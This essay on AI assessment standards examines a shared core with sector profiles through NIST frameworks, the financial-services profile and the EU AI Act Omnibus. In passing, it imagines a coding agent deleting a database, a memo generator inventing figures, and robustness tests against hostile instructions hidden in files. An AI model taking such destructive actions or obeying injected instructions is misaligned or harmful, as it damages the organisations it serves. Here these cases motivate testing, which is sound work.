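# One AI assessment standard for many sectors: a shared core with sector profiles

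## What a shared core and a sector profile are

An AI assessment standard is a published document that sets out what requirements an AI system must meet and how to check that it does. Standards bodies can write one standard for all AI, a separate one for each sector, or a shared *core* with *sector profiles*. The core applies to every AI system in scope, whatever its sector, and a sector profile adapts the core to one sector by selecting, refining or adding requirements. The *assessment* is the whole examination of a system against the standard, including tests, documents and audit.

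Three examples make it easier to judge whether the split can work. A hospital runs a clinical triage assistant, which reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how soon a clinician should see them. A bank uses a credit-memo generator, which reads a company's accounts and drafts the memo that a loan committee uses to make its decision. A software firm uses a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands in the firm's codebase. All three systems might run on the same language model, but they fail in very different ways. The triage assistant can tell someone having a heart attack to wait until Monday, the memo generator can invent a figure for the borrower's debt, and the coding agent can delete a database. Could one standard be useful to all three organisations, and would a pass in the hospital mean anything to the bank?

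### What a standard can fix

A standard can fix a vocabulary, a process, a test method, a threshold and a report format. People who disagree about "one standard" may be thinking of different items on that list. A core can plausibly hold the vocabulary, the report format, most of the process and an outline of the test methods. Thresholds, the measured values a system must reach to pass, mostly have to come from the sector.

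Existing work combines these items in different ways. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a machine-learning fairness standard that IEEE, the engineers' association, is developing to cover definitions, metrics and test cases. Another fairness standard, TSFARAIS, has detailed procedures and a template for the final report.

Vocabulary is easy to divide between the core and the profiles. *The ModSpec Model*, from the Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), a body that standardises map data, is a standard for writing modular standards. It lets the core hold definitions for everyone, while any requirement on how to use a term goes in the module that uses it. For instance, a core could define "incident", and the medical profile would specify which incidents a hospital has to report. Sectors need to share the definition, because sharing only the word settles little. On 29 September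 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but, as Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, it left the existing legal definitions unchanged.

Process means the steps an organisation has to follow, such as identifying risks, recording changes and monitoring the system after release. Most of these steps carry over easily between sectors. The hospital and the bank can both keep a list of risks, for example, even though the risks will differ. Many of the steps are already in existing guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

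Test methods are harder. A test method is a described procedure that independent parties can repeat to measure one property of a system. One such property is robustness, which is roughly how stable a system's performance stays when its inputs change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word is too abstract to use until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand, and that both depend on the use, the data and the model. A medical imaging system may have to cope with a different scanner or radiation dose. For the triage assistant, the relevant change might be a misspelled symptom; for the memo generator, a set of restated accounts; and for the coding agent, a hostile instruction hidden in a file. The general method of changing the input and measuring what happens to the output is the same each time,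 so a core could contain it with blanks for each sector to fill in.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) calls these blanks "hooks". Its example is a general robustness standard that defines families of tests for unfamiliar data, calibration (whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right) and failure under stress. Profiles then supply the targets and acceptance criteria. This lets laboratories reuse their tools and expertise across sectors. But a family doesn't specify the exact test, so two laboratories working from the same family could measure quite different things.

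Before setting a threshold, a sector has to choose what to measure, and different sectors need different measures. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some good videos. The shop may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most thieves, even if it raises some false alarms. The triage assistant looks more like the shop's system, since a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. A core that set a single passing mark on one of these measures would be wrong for some sectors.

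A core can avoid setting the number by having evaluators check a system against its developer's own claims. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes this from checking a system against outside criteria. If the memo generator's developer claims that 99% of its figures match the source accounts, the evaluator can test that claim. NTIA notes that this kind of evaluation lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. However, a developer who claims little will pass easily, and somebody still has to decide whether 99% is good enough for lending.

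The last item is the report format, which may matter more than it seems to. The Center for Audit Quality, an accountancy group, told NTIA that a consistent format lets readers compare reports from different engagements. OGC goes further and requires every certificate to state all the parameter values used in the tests. Such a rule is close to essential for a core with blanks in it. Without it, a reader would see "passed the robustness test" on both the hospital's certificate and the bank's, and could not tell that the hospital's assessor had tested spelling mistakes while the bank's had tested restated accounts.

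### What a profile may do to the core

Information technology committees were already using profiles in the 1990s, when base standards offered so many options that two products could both comply and still fail to work together. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Framework and taxonomy of International Standardized Profiles* (1998), from the two main international standards bodies, defines a profile as a set of base standards together with the chosen options and parameters needed for a particular function. It also sets the rule that matters most here: "Profiles shall not contradict base standards."

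If *C* is the set of systems that meet the core and *P* is the set that meet a profile, the rule requires *P* ⊆ *C*. Any system that meets the profile therefore also meets the core, but a system can meet the core and fail the profile. For example, if one system is certified under a medical profile *M* and another under a financial profile *F*, someone who sees the two certificates knows that both systems met the core, but doesn't know what else they have in common.

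A profile can do five things to a core, and some fit the rule better than others.

Selecting from the core's options is the mildest way a profile can adapt it. DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, covers many storage media. Under DICOM (2019), a standard profile for stored images must follow the base standard unchanged and support only one medium.

To refine a requirement is to narrow it within the limits the base allows. In an early version of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, the base specification states how often a data element may appear in a record. HL7's *Conformance Rules* let a profile set other values within those limits. For example, where the base allows any number of entries, a profile could require exactly one.

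Standards for medical equipment often add requirements to a shared core. IEC (2010) sets requirements for medical electrical equipment used in the home, in addition to the general safety standard for all medical electrical equipment. Every added requirement shrinks *P*, so *P* stays inside *C*.

The rule against contradicting the core starts to matter when a profile modifies a requirement. In the same medical family, particular standards may "supplement or modify" the general requirements, according to the description of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005). Whether a modification contradicts the core depends on its direction. If the core requires 90% recall and the medical profile raises that to 95%, the profile has refined the requirement. If the profile lowers it to 85%, a system can pass the profile and fail the core. If the profile replaces recall with precision, neither result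 implies the other. A profile can also make a much lighter change by modifying only the guidance around a requirement. NIST (2026) drafted an "overlay", its word for a tailored version of its general security catalogue, for AI systems that make predictions. The draft format allows changes to the wording of the requirements themselves. However, NIST marked all eleven sample entries in its summary table for new guidance, one for a parameter value and none for a change of wording. That is a small sample from an early outline, but it suggests that a profile can adapt a general requirement quite a lot without rewording it.

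The last operation is to waive a requirement, which the older rules strictly limit. Under ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (1997), the editor's final text of the same report, an unconditional mandatory requirement stays mandatory in every profile. A profile may declare an *option* out of scope or prohibit it. It may also settle whether a conditional requirement applies. Suppose the core says that if a system can run commands on a computer, it must be tested for whether it stays within its permissions. The coding profile makes that test mandatory, and the triage profile puts it out of scope because the assistant runs no commands. Both profiles are consistent with the core. Drafters could handle many apparent waivers by writing such conditions into the core, provided they anticipate the cases.

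A document that borrows from the core can be a good standard even if conforming to that document does not mean conforming to the core. ISO/IEC's 2004 committee draft *Information technology — Metadata Interoperability and Bindings (MDIB)* called such a document a "derived standard" and reserved "profile" for documents where conformance does carry over. The draft had no official standing, but the distinction is useful because "based on the core" can describe either kind of document.

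The no-contradiction rule is also easy to satisfy with a weak core. OGC recommends keeping the core as simple as possible, and its rules permit a core that is empty or contains only recommendations. Every profile is consistent with a core with no requirements. The bank can therefore rely on the hospital's certificate only for what the core requires. The people who write the core face a trade-off, because adding requirements makes a pass more informative across sectors but also means that some sector will need an exception more often.

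### Who checks, and what they check

*Conformity assessment* is the formal check that a product, system or organisation meets a standard or a law. BSI, the British standards body, lists testing, inspection and certification among its forms. The maker (first-party), a customer (second-party) or an independent body (third-party) can do the assessment. Certification is a third-party assessment that ends in a written assurance. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that outside certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, provide certification.

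A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding law. This gives harmonised standards unusual weight under the EU's AI Act, which sets general duties for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to them. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act's article on accuracy and robustness contains no metrics or acceptable levels. If the standards are equally general, each provider has to work out for itself what the law requires.

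A *management-system standard* covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product performs. ISO writes these standards to a common structure. Certifying a management system is separate from certifying a product, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification schemes, covers the two in separate annexes.

The difference matters for AI because an assessor may be looking at an organisation, a model or a deployed system, and a good result for one does not show that the others would do well. The bank may have excellent procedures but still use a memo generator that makes up numbers. The underlying model may do well in its developer's tests, but the deployed generator also includes the bank's instructions, its document search and the analyst who is supposed to check the draft. Changing any of those can change the error rate, even if the model stays the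 same.

OGC's rules also limit what can count as a core, because every module must apply to a subtype of whatever the core applies to. A core about organisations therefore cannot have a profile that tests deployed triage assistants, because a triage assistant is not a type of organisation. A standards body could write both documents and recommend using them together, but passing the one for assistants would not imply passing the one for organisations. OGC does allow a broader parent category for requirements common to both, but an organisation and a piece of software would probably share few.

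### The NTIA proposal

NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed the modular idea for AI in its March 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report says NTIA received more than 1,400 comments after asking for public views in April 2023. NTIA reasoned that independent evaluations should generally use repeatable methods and present results in standard formats, but that automated vehicles and test scoring are so different that some parts of an evaluation have to vary by sector. For example, what counts as problematic discrimination depends on the law and norms of housing, employment or finance, and no measurement method can settle that.

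NTIA suggested a set of "parent standards" for examining particular processes, attributes or risks. Evaluators would combine these with standards suited to the industry or the type of model. NTIA thought that, with enough money and coordination across sectors, standards bodies could reach a baseline of common elements, supplemented by modules for an application domain or for foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses). It offered this as one possible outcome and did not work out what the baseline would contain. Salesforce had commented to NTIA that the United States did not yet have accepted AI definitions, thresholds and norms on which to build evaluation tools.

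The proposal allows modules by sector and by type of model, and the two divisions need not match. NIST divides its security overlays by type of model. As of October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (the project's new name since the executive order) planned separate overlays for generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers, with none for medicine or finance. Coding is hardly a sector like medicine, and both the hospital and the bank may use coding agents. A bank's coding agent could fall under a financial profile, an agent profile or both. If both apply, somebody has to make sure that they agree with each other and with the core.

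There are four competing positions on how much of an assessment sectors should share. Supporters of a core with profiles think that sectors have enough requirements in common to justify writing them once, and that profiles can cover the differences while staying tied to the core. Supporters of separate sector standards think that harms, evidence and regulators differ so much that each sector should write and run its own assessment. Supporters of one general standard would apply nearly the same requirements everywhere and keep sector additions few, so that a pass means the same thing in every sector. Others would share only a method for arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and would leave the choice of tests to each case.

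## The case for a shared core with sector profiles

The idea of leaving hooks for sectors to fill is part of a longer argument, which Piercosma Bisconti and Marcello Galisai begin in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* by observing that AI is rarely a whole product. It is usually one component of a larger system that includes other software, people and procedures, and the harm it does depends on all of them. Their example is a model that predicts when a machine will break down. The prediction has little effect by itself. The risk comes from how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response, and whether false alarms make staff stop trusting the warnings. Likewise, an invented debt figure in a credit memo does little damage if the analyst catches it, but could cost the bank a lot of money if the loan committee wrongly assumes that somebody has checked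 it.

If harm depends on where a system is used, so does the acceptable amount of error. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Similarly, logs that are good enough for a retail chatbot would not meet the needs of a forensic audit in law enforcement. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that a general standard cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector.

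Bisconti and Galisai still prefer a shared standard to separate sector standards, because they think methods of measurement are much more general than thresholds. A general standard can sort AI systems by function, such as classification, prediction or generation, and specify which properties to measure for each. It can also set out how developers should organise their evidence. Without shared methods, every developer would have to devise its own way to prove that its system is adequate, and assessors would face an unfamiliar kind of evidence each time.

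Their main example is a clinical profile for triage, which adds a minimum sensitivity (also called recall) and a minimum specificity (the share of patients without an emergency whom the system correctly does not flag) to the core's robustness tests. The system must reach both minimums within a stated range of prevalence (the share of patients who have an emergency). Its confidence estimates must also stay calibrated across specified demographic groups.

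Some made-up numbers show why a profile would include prevalence. Suppose the triage assistant catches 95% of emergencies and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. In an emergency department where 20% of patients have a real emergency, it would raise 1,900 correct alarms and 800 false ones for every 10,000 patients. On a telephone advice line where only 1% do, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones for the same number of patients. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but about nine in ten alarms on the telephone line are false, and the nurses would probably start ignoring them. The sector therefore has to supply the conditions of use as well as the passing mark.

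The second example is rail. Bisconti and Galisai say that a rail profile could use the same base tests with entirely different thresholds and operating conditions, though they don't give any. For a camera system that looks for obstacles on the track, the profile might require tests in fog and at night, and set a limit on false alarms that reflects the cost of stopping a train.

Splitting the standard in two adds some work, because the developer has to assemble evidence from both layers and the authorities have to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other has checked something.

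They also admit that a family of tests is hard to make precise enough for conformity assessment, partly because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They would therefore require measured properties to stay stable instead of requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would take a baseline measurement with the random seeds and software versions fixed, vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report how much the results changed. This seems sensible, but the paper proposes a design and doesn't report a trial in which anyone wrote a core, attached two profiles and tested systems against both.

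### The NIST framework and its financial profile

The most developed working example comes from American finance, and its core is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Its four functions are *govern*, which covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture; *map*, which covers working out what a system is for and what could go wrong with it; *measure*, which covers assessing and tracking those risks; and *manage*, which covers deciding what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which describe outcomes an organisation should reach.

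NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. Its Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, identifies risks of generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. Since that profile covers a type of technology, the hospital, the bank and the software firm could all use it.

The financial industry produced its own profile, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, in February 2026 through the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced it together with a lexicon of AI terms. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework, reports that more than 100 financial entities were involved.

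The institute had already used this approach in an earlier profile, which adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to banks. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that the earlier profile condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into a concise set of statements. Nearly 50 financial institutions use it. This is a good practical argument for profiles, because a bank with several regulators would much rather answer one set of questions than several overlapping ones.

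For AI, the Cyber Risk Institute kept NIST's hierarchy of functions, categories and subcategories and added a level at the bottom. Its *Response to Consultation*, a 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls this level a "fourth tier". The tier consists of 230 control objectives, which are policies, processes or operational steps that reduce a risk. By KPMG's count, 81 come under the govern function, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage.

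Most institutions don't have to address all 230 objectives. A bank first fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. The questionnaire covers six subjects, including how sensitive the bank's data is and how much it relies on outside AI suppliers. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bank starts with the descriptions of the most advanced stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any one of the six statements fits. The objectives are cumulative, with 21 applying at the Initial stage, 126 at Minimal, 193 at Evolving and all 230 at Embedded.

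The result depends a good deal on judgement. FTI Consulting imagines a bank with a customer chatbot and a ChatGPT subscription for all its employees. The bank might belong at the second stage if employees only use ChatGPT for minor tasks, but if one of them pastes in customer data, its exposure may be greater than it realises. In that case, FTI Consulting suggests the third stage as the cautious choice, which adds 67 objectives. The bank also needs an inventory of its AI uses before it can answer the questionnaire properly, although building that inventory is part of implementing the framework.

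The objective GV-1.1.1 shows how closely the profile fits the core. It belongs to the govern function, which calls for a culture of risk management. Its category, GV-1, calls for transparent and effective policies for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. GV-1 uses NIST's exact wording, which Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) reproduces. The subcategory, GV-1.1, narrows this to legal and regulatory requirements, which the organisation should understand, manage and document.

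The financial layer begins at the next level. Under GV-1.1.1, a bank must identify the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and operations, and keep checking that it complies as they change. A companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for every objective, or 1,150 sample controls and 920 examples in all. For the memo generator, a bank might put someone in charge of tracking changes to lending rules. It could then show an assessor a register of those rules and the dated changes it made to its lending policy.

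A hospital could file its evidence on medical law under the same NIST subcategory, and an assessor who knew the hierarchy would find it in the same place. To that extent, the modular approach does what its supporters say it will. The sector added a great deal of detail without having to rewrite the core.

Because the stages are cumulative, any two banks that fully apply the framework share the 21 first-stage objectives, but they may share no others. KPMG says that a subcategory generally contains three to five objectives, which implies at least 46 or so subcategories. A bank at the first stage therefore has no objectives to meet in more than half of them.

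The framework is also voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), so a bank can ignore it. It may still carry some weight in practice. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that state regulators look to such guidance to understand emerging best practices.

### Modular governance or modular evaluation

It is less clear what the financial framework shows about *assessing* AI. Its objectives describe what an organisation does. For the imaginary bank's chatbot, FTI Consulting picks out objectives on evaluating suppliers, writing service agreements, monitoring performance in production and responding to incidents, none of which sets a level of performance that the chatbot has to reach. Neither FTI Consulting nor KPMG describes an objective with a passing mark, and KPMG adds that the framework "is not considered a risk assessment".

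Suppose two banks buy the same memo generator. One investigates if more than one figure in 1,000 is wrong, while the other tolerates one in 50. If each bank writes down its limit, monitors the errors and acts when the generator exceeds the limit, each can reasonably claim to have met the monitoring objective, even though the second bank accepts an error rate 20 times as high. Bisconti and Galisai wanted the sector to set a numerical limit, but here the sector has mostly left that to each bank.

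The financial framework is therefore good evidence for modular governance. It shows that a sector can keep the structure of a general account of AI risk management and make it much more specific. Modular *evaluation* would need at least two sectors that used the same family of tests with their own thresholds, and independent laboratories that got similar results from those tests. The financial framework doesn't cover this. That is hardly a defect in a governance framework, but it means the framework doesn't prove that one standard can test a triage assistant, a memo generator and a coding agent.

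The defenders reply that generative systems can produce different outputs over time even under identical conditions, a point the Cyber Risk Institute stresses in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The institute therefore wants regulators to move from fixed software tests towards continuous monitoring, evaluations of output consistency, and spot checks by experts. It adds that banks may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision, so they should test the limits of its performance, validate its inputs and outputs, and deploy it in stages. On this view, governance is how a bank evaluates a system whose behaviour keeps changing, and a test at launch would soon be out of date.

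Thresholds should also vary within finance. OCC (2026), a guide for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure or misuse. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A bank may well have both, and an error rate that is acceptable for the drafting model could be far too high for an agent that pays suppliers.

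These points count against a single test at launch and a single number for every financial use, but they don't remove the need for numbers. A bank that monitors the consistency of its memo generator still has to decide how much inconsistency is too much, and an expert who finds three bad memos in a sample of 100 has to know whether three is acceptable. Variable outputs make measurement harder, but Bisconti and Galisai already allow for that by asking laboratories to report the variation. A profile can also set its thresholds by use, as in their clinical example, which applies only to triage. The Cyber Risk Institute's members include the institutions that would have to meet any thresholds. They know a lot about what is practical, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that let them choose the numbers.

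A more modest version of the reply, that governance may have to come first, seems easier to defend. Perhaps nobody yet knows what error rate is right for a credit memo. Where thresholds are unknown, Bisconti and Galisai would have standards require a staged release, with monitoring to catch early signs of harm. Banks that did this for a few years could build up the data a sector needs to choose a sensible threshold. But the data would be useful only if the banks counted errors in the same way. If one bank counted every wrong digit and another counted only the mistakes that changed a lending decision, the sector could not use their figures to set a common threshold. A shared test method would therefore probably have to come before a shared threshold, and the financial framework does not yet provide such a method.

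Even on governance, finance has not settled on one structure. The OCC guide, from November 2026, has sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Much of the content is familiar, including supplier risk, performance monitoring and human oversight, but it is not organised under NIST's four functions. The guide also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A national bank could organise all its evidence by NIST's hierarchy and then meet an examiner working from a different list. Matching the two lists is presumably not very difficult, but somebody has to do it and keep it up to date, which is work that a shared core was partly meant to avoid.

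### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST's next profile may come closer to evaluation. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out a plan for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would guide operators towards particular risk management practices and help them turn what they need from an AI system into requirements for developers and suppliers. It would be unusually broad for a sector profile, covering both the hospital and the bank, because the US government counts health care and financial services as critical infrastructure.

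Several of its examples concern the properties of systems as well as the conduct of organisations. Sheh and Stanley mention cybersecurity agents with tested guardrails; plant-monitoring systems that operators watch for changes that take the AI outside the conditions in which it was verified; and systems that predict a facility's stability, with performance guarantees that others can verify. They promise "measurable" steps and support for rigorous testing. If the finished profile specified how to measure such properties and let each sector set its own limits, it would be close to what Bisconti and Galisai have in mind.

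The critical infrastructure profile could also conflict with the financial profile. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and explainability among the stringent requirements of critical infrastructure. In its submission, the Cyber Risk Institute questions whether either is realistic for advanced models. A bank that followed both profiles might face a requirement in one that the institute, which wrote the other, considers unrealistic. NIST could avoid this by requiring determinism only where software controls physical equipment, such as a valve or a train's brakes. The infrastructure profile is still a concept note, which names topics but sets no requirements, so NIST has time to add such a condition.

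Work on the profile appeared to have made little progress by the autumn. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the concept note but no draft of the profile. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that operators of US critical infrastructure are meanwhile adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

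The core is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March briefing, listed the revision among the institute's tasks. In August the online text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

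If NIST only deletes those references, the hierarchy may survive intact and the financial framework would need little work. But if NIST moves or rewrites subcategories, the Cyber Risk Institute will have to check its 230 objectives against the new text, and banks that organized their evidence by the old labels will have to reorganize it. Such a change requires more work with each additional sector that builds a profile on the framework. The sectors also have limited control over when a change happens. This revision began with a White House instruction, and neither hospitals nor banks had asked for it.

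## The case for letting each sector run its own assessment

A sector that wrote and ran its own assessment would not have to redo the work whenever somebody else revised the core. Medical-device makers and much of European industry want this kind of independence, and in 2026 they nearly got it into EU law.

Supporters of sector-run assessment start from what a device maker already has to do. In the EU, the developer of the triage assistant would probably have to comply with the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and a developer of AI for laboratory tests with the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). *Responding to criticisms of the Annex I merger* (2026), from the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, lists the main duties as clinical evaluation, risk and quality management, surveillance after sale, and scrutiny by a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a government.

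Sector assessors also know the hazards of their field. Someone who has spent years reading clinical evidence will ask how many heart attacks the triage assistant missed, in which patients, and what the nurse did next. A general AI assessor may know far more about language models, but could accept a test in which every patient was young and typed in perfect English. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device makers' association MedTech Europe, argues that applying the AI Act on top of device law complicates compliance and delays patients' access to new technology without raising standards.

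The two layers can also conflict. DIGITALEUROPE points out that the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", while device law allows a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it. A developer could eliminate nearly all missed emergencies by having the assistant send everyone to hospital at once, but then it would be useless for triage. DIGITALEUROPE probably overstates this conflict, because the AI Act also allows some residual risk. Its other example is more convincing. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while the trigger in device law is a "significant change". If the developer moves the triage assistant to a newer language model, it may need to be reassessed under one law but not the other.

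There may also be too few assessors. In April 2026, DIGITALEUROPE reported that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose usual assessor was not among them would have to switch or hire a second one.

Device makers have reason to fear delays. According to DIGITALEUROPE, certifying a device used to take 9 to 12 months, but after the MDR and IVDR replaced the older rules, it took one to two years and cost 260% more. Those delays came from a reform of sector law, so a sector's own assessment can become slow and expensive even without a general AI law.

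### The fight over Annex I

The AI Act covers AI in products through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and radio equipment. For high-risk AI in these products, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars and aircraft. For these products, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to build AI requirements into the sector law instead.

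In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would give device makers more time but keep both layers of rules. A month later, in a separate revision of device law, the Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

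In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published on 12 March, associations for carmakers, device makers, railway suppliers and many others asked the EU to move sectors that already had product-safety rules from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament adopted that position two weeks later, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep the parallel requirements.

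MedTech Europe's *reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree on 28 April and reached a deal on 6 May. Machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A, under both regimes. MedTech Europe says the industrial exemption followed sustained pressure from Germany. If so, the split reflects bargaining more than which sector is better suited to running its own assessment. The official reasons for moving machinery were possible overlaps, a need for simpler rules and the "specific nature" of the sector. A device maker could give much the same reasons for moving medical devices.

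The industry campaign also asked for less than separate sector standards. DIGITALEUROPE insisted that every high-risk obligation would remain and that only the procedure would change. Parliament wanted to stop the Commission from going beyond the AI Act's requirements when it carried them into sector law. That would have made the general requirements a maximum, whereas a sector profile can normally add to its core. Both sides expected most of the assessment's AI content to come from the general law, and they disagreed mainly about who should run the assessment.

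In substance, the European Union's machinery rules look a lot like a core with a sector profile. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act. A robot maker therefore gets a single assessment under machinery law, but much of what it has to prove will come from the AI Act.

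### The rules for sectors under both regimes

The Omnibus includes several measures to reduce the overlap for products that stay in Section A. The most important is the equivalence rule in Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector law already gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, requirements and conditions. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

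Under this rule, the general complaint about duplication has to be tested one requirement at a time. If the MDR's risk management protects the triage assistant's patients as well as the AI Act's does, the developer may be able to do it once. If the MDR doesn't require the developer to examine the training data for bias, that requirement stays. The rule is effectively a conditional waiver from the core. The condition is sensible, but the Commission will have to decide what counts as equivalent protection when the two laws describe their goals differently.

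Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies "without undue delay" to develop documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector law together. According to the law's recitals, these documents should build on the harmonised standards for both laws. They are meant to cut repeated testing, paperwork and reporting. If the drafters succeed, a device maker could follow one joint standard and be presumed to conform with both laws. However, the joint work depends on general AI standards that are late.

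Article 28(8) addresses the shortage of assessors. A body that wants to work under both the AI Act and a Section A law can submit one application and go through one combined assessment of its competence. If it is designated under several of those laws, it needs only one AI Act designation for all of them. The combined procedure is available only where the sector law provides for it, so it may not help every sector at once. Under a separate provision, existing notified bodies can already assess AI in the products they cover if the authorities have checked that they have the necessary competence, but they must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. These provisions make applying easier for the 24 or so medical bodies that did not plan to, but those bodies may still not want the work.

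The Omnibus also lists codes that describe what each body is competent to assess. Some codes refer to product laws and others to types of technology, such as image processing, generative AI and "Agentic AI". The assessor of a triage assistant built on a language model would presumably need both a medical code and a generative AI code. The EU evidently doubts that knowing the sector's hazards is enough, and this seems right. A clinician may be excellent at judging whether the advice is safe but not think to check whether rewording the symptoms changes the advice.

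The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, but most of these measures do not exist yet. The law firm SZA notes that how the two regimes interact will largely depend on future delegated acts, standards and guidelines. The guidelines are due by 1 August 2027, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the equivalence acts. The high-risk requirements for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028, so once device makers learn which requirements the Commission has limited, they may have only a year before they must meet the rest.

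### Where the €600,000 comes from

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement welcoming the May deal, claims that moving machinery saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. This is an industry estimate, and the way it was derived does not show that these costs are duplicated.

DIGITALEUROPE's March letter cites the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the initial cost for a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk AI system at up to €319,000. DIGITALEUROPE adds costs that it thinks the Commission did not fully capture: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of management time. The three euro amounts alone total €619,000, so the headline figure is presumably a rounded sum.

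The extra items come from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop or use AI. The staff cost is what some AI providers expected to pay, and the certification cost is one medical technology company's estimate. *European AI Standards* does not add these items to the Commission's figure in its discussion of costs. Adding them could count some work twice, since the Commission's estimate may already include part of it.

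More importantly, nobody in this chain measured duplication. The €600,000 is the estimated cost of complying with the AI Act, whether or not sector law already requires the same work. Moving machinery to Section B saves only the cost of work that a company would otherwise do twice. If that were a quarter of the total, the saving would be €150,000. DIGITALEUROPE cannot easily claim that the whole cost disappears while also claiming that every obligation remains.

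The firm in the estimate is not very typical either. DIGITALEUROPE also puts the total burden at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers. A firm that paid €600,000 in the first year and DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €150,000 in each of the next four would pay €1.2 million. At that rate, €31 billion would cover about 26,000 firms, or just over 1% of the manufacturers.

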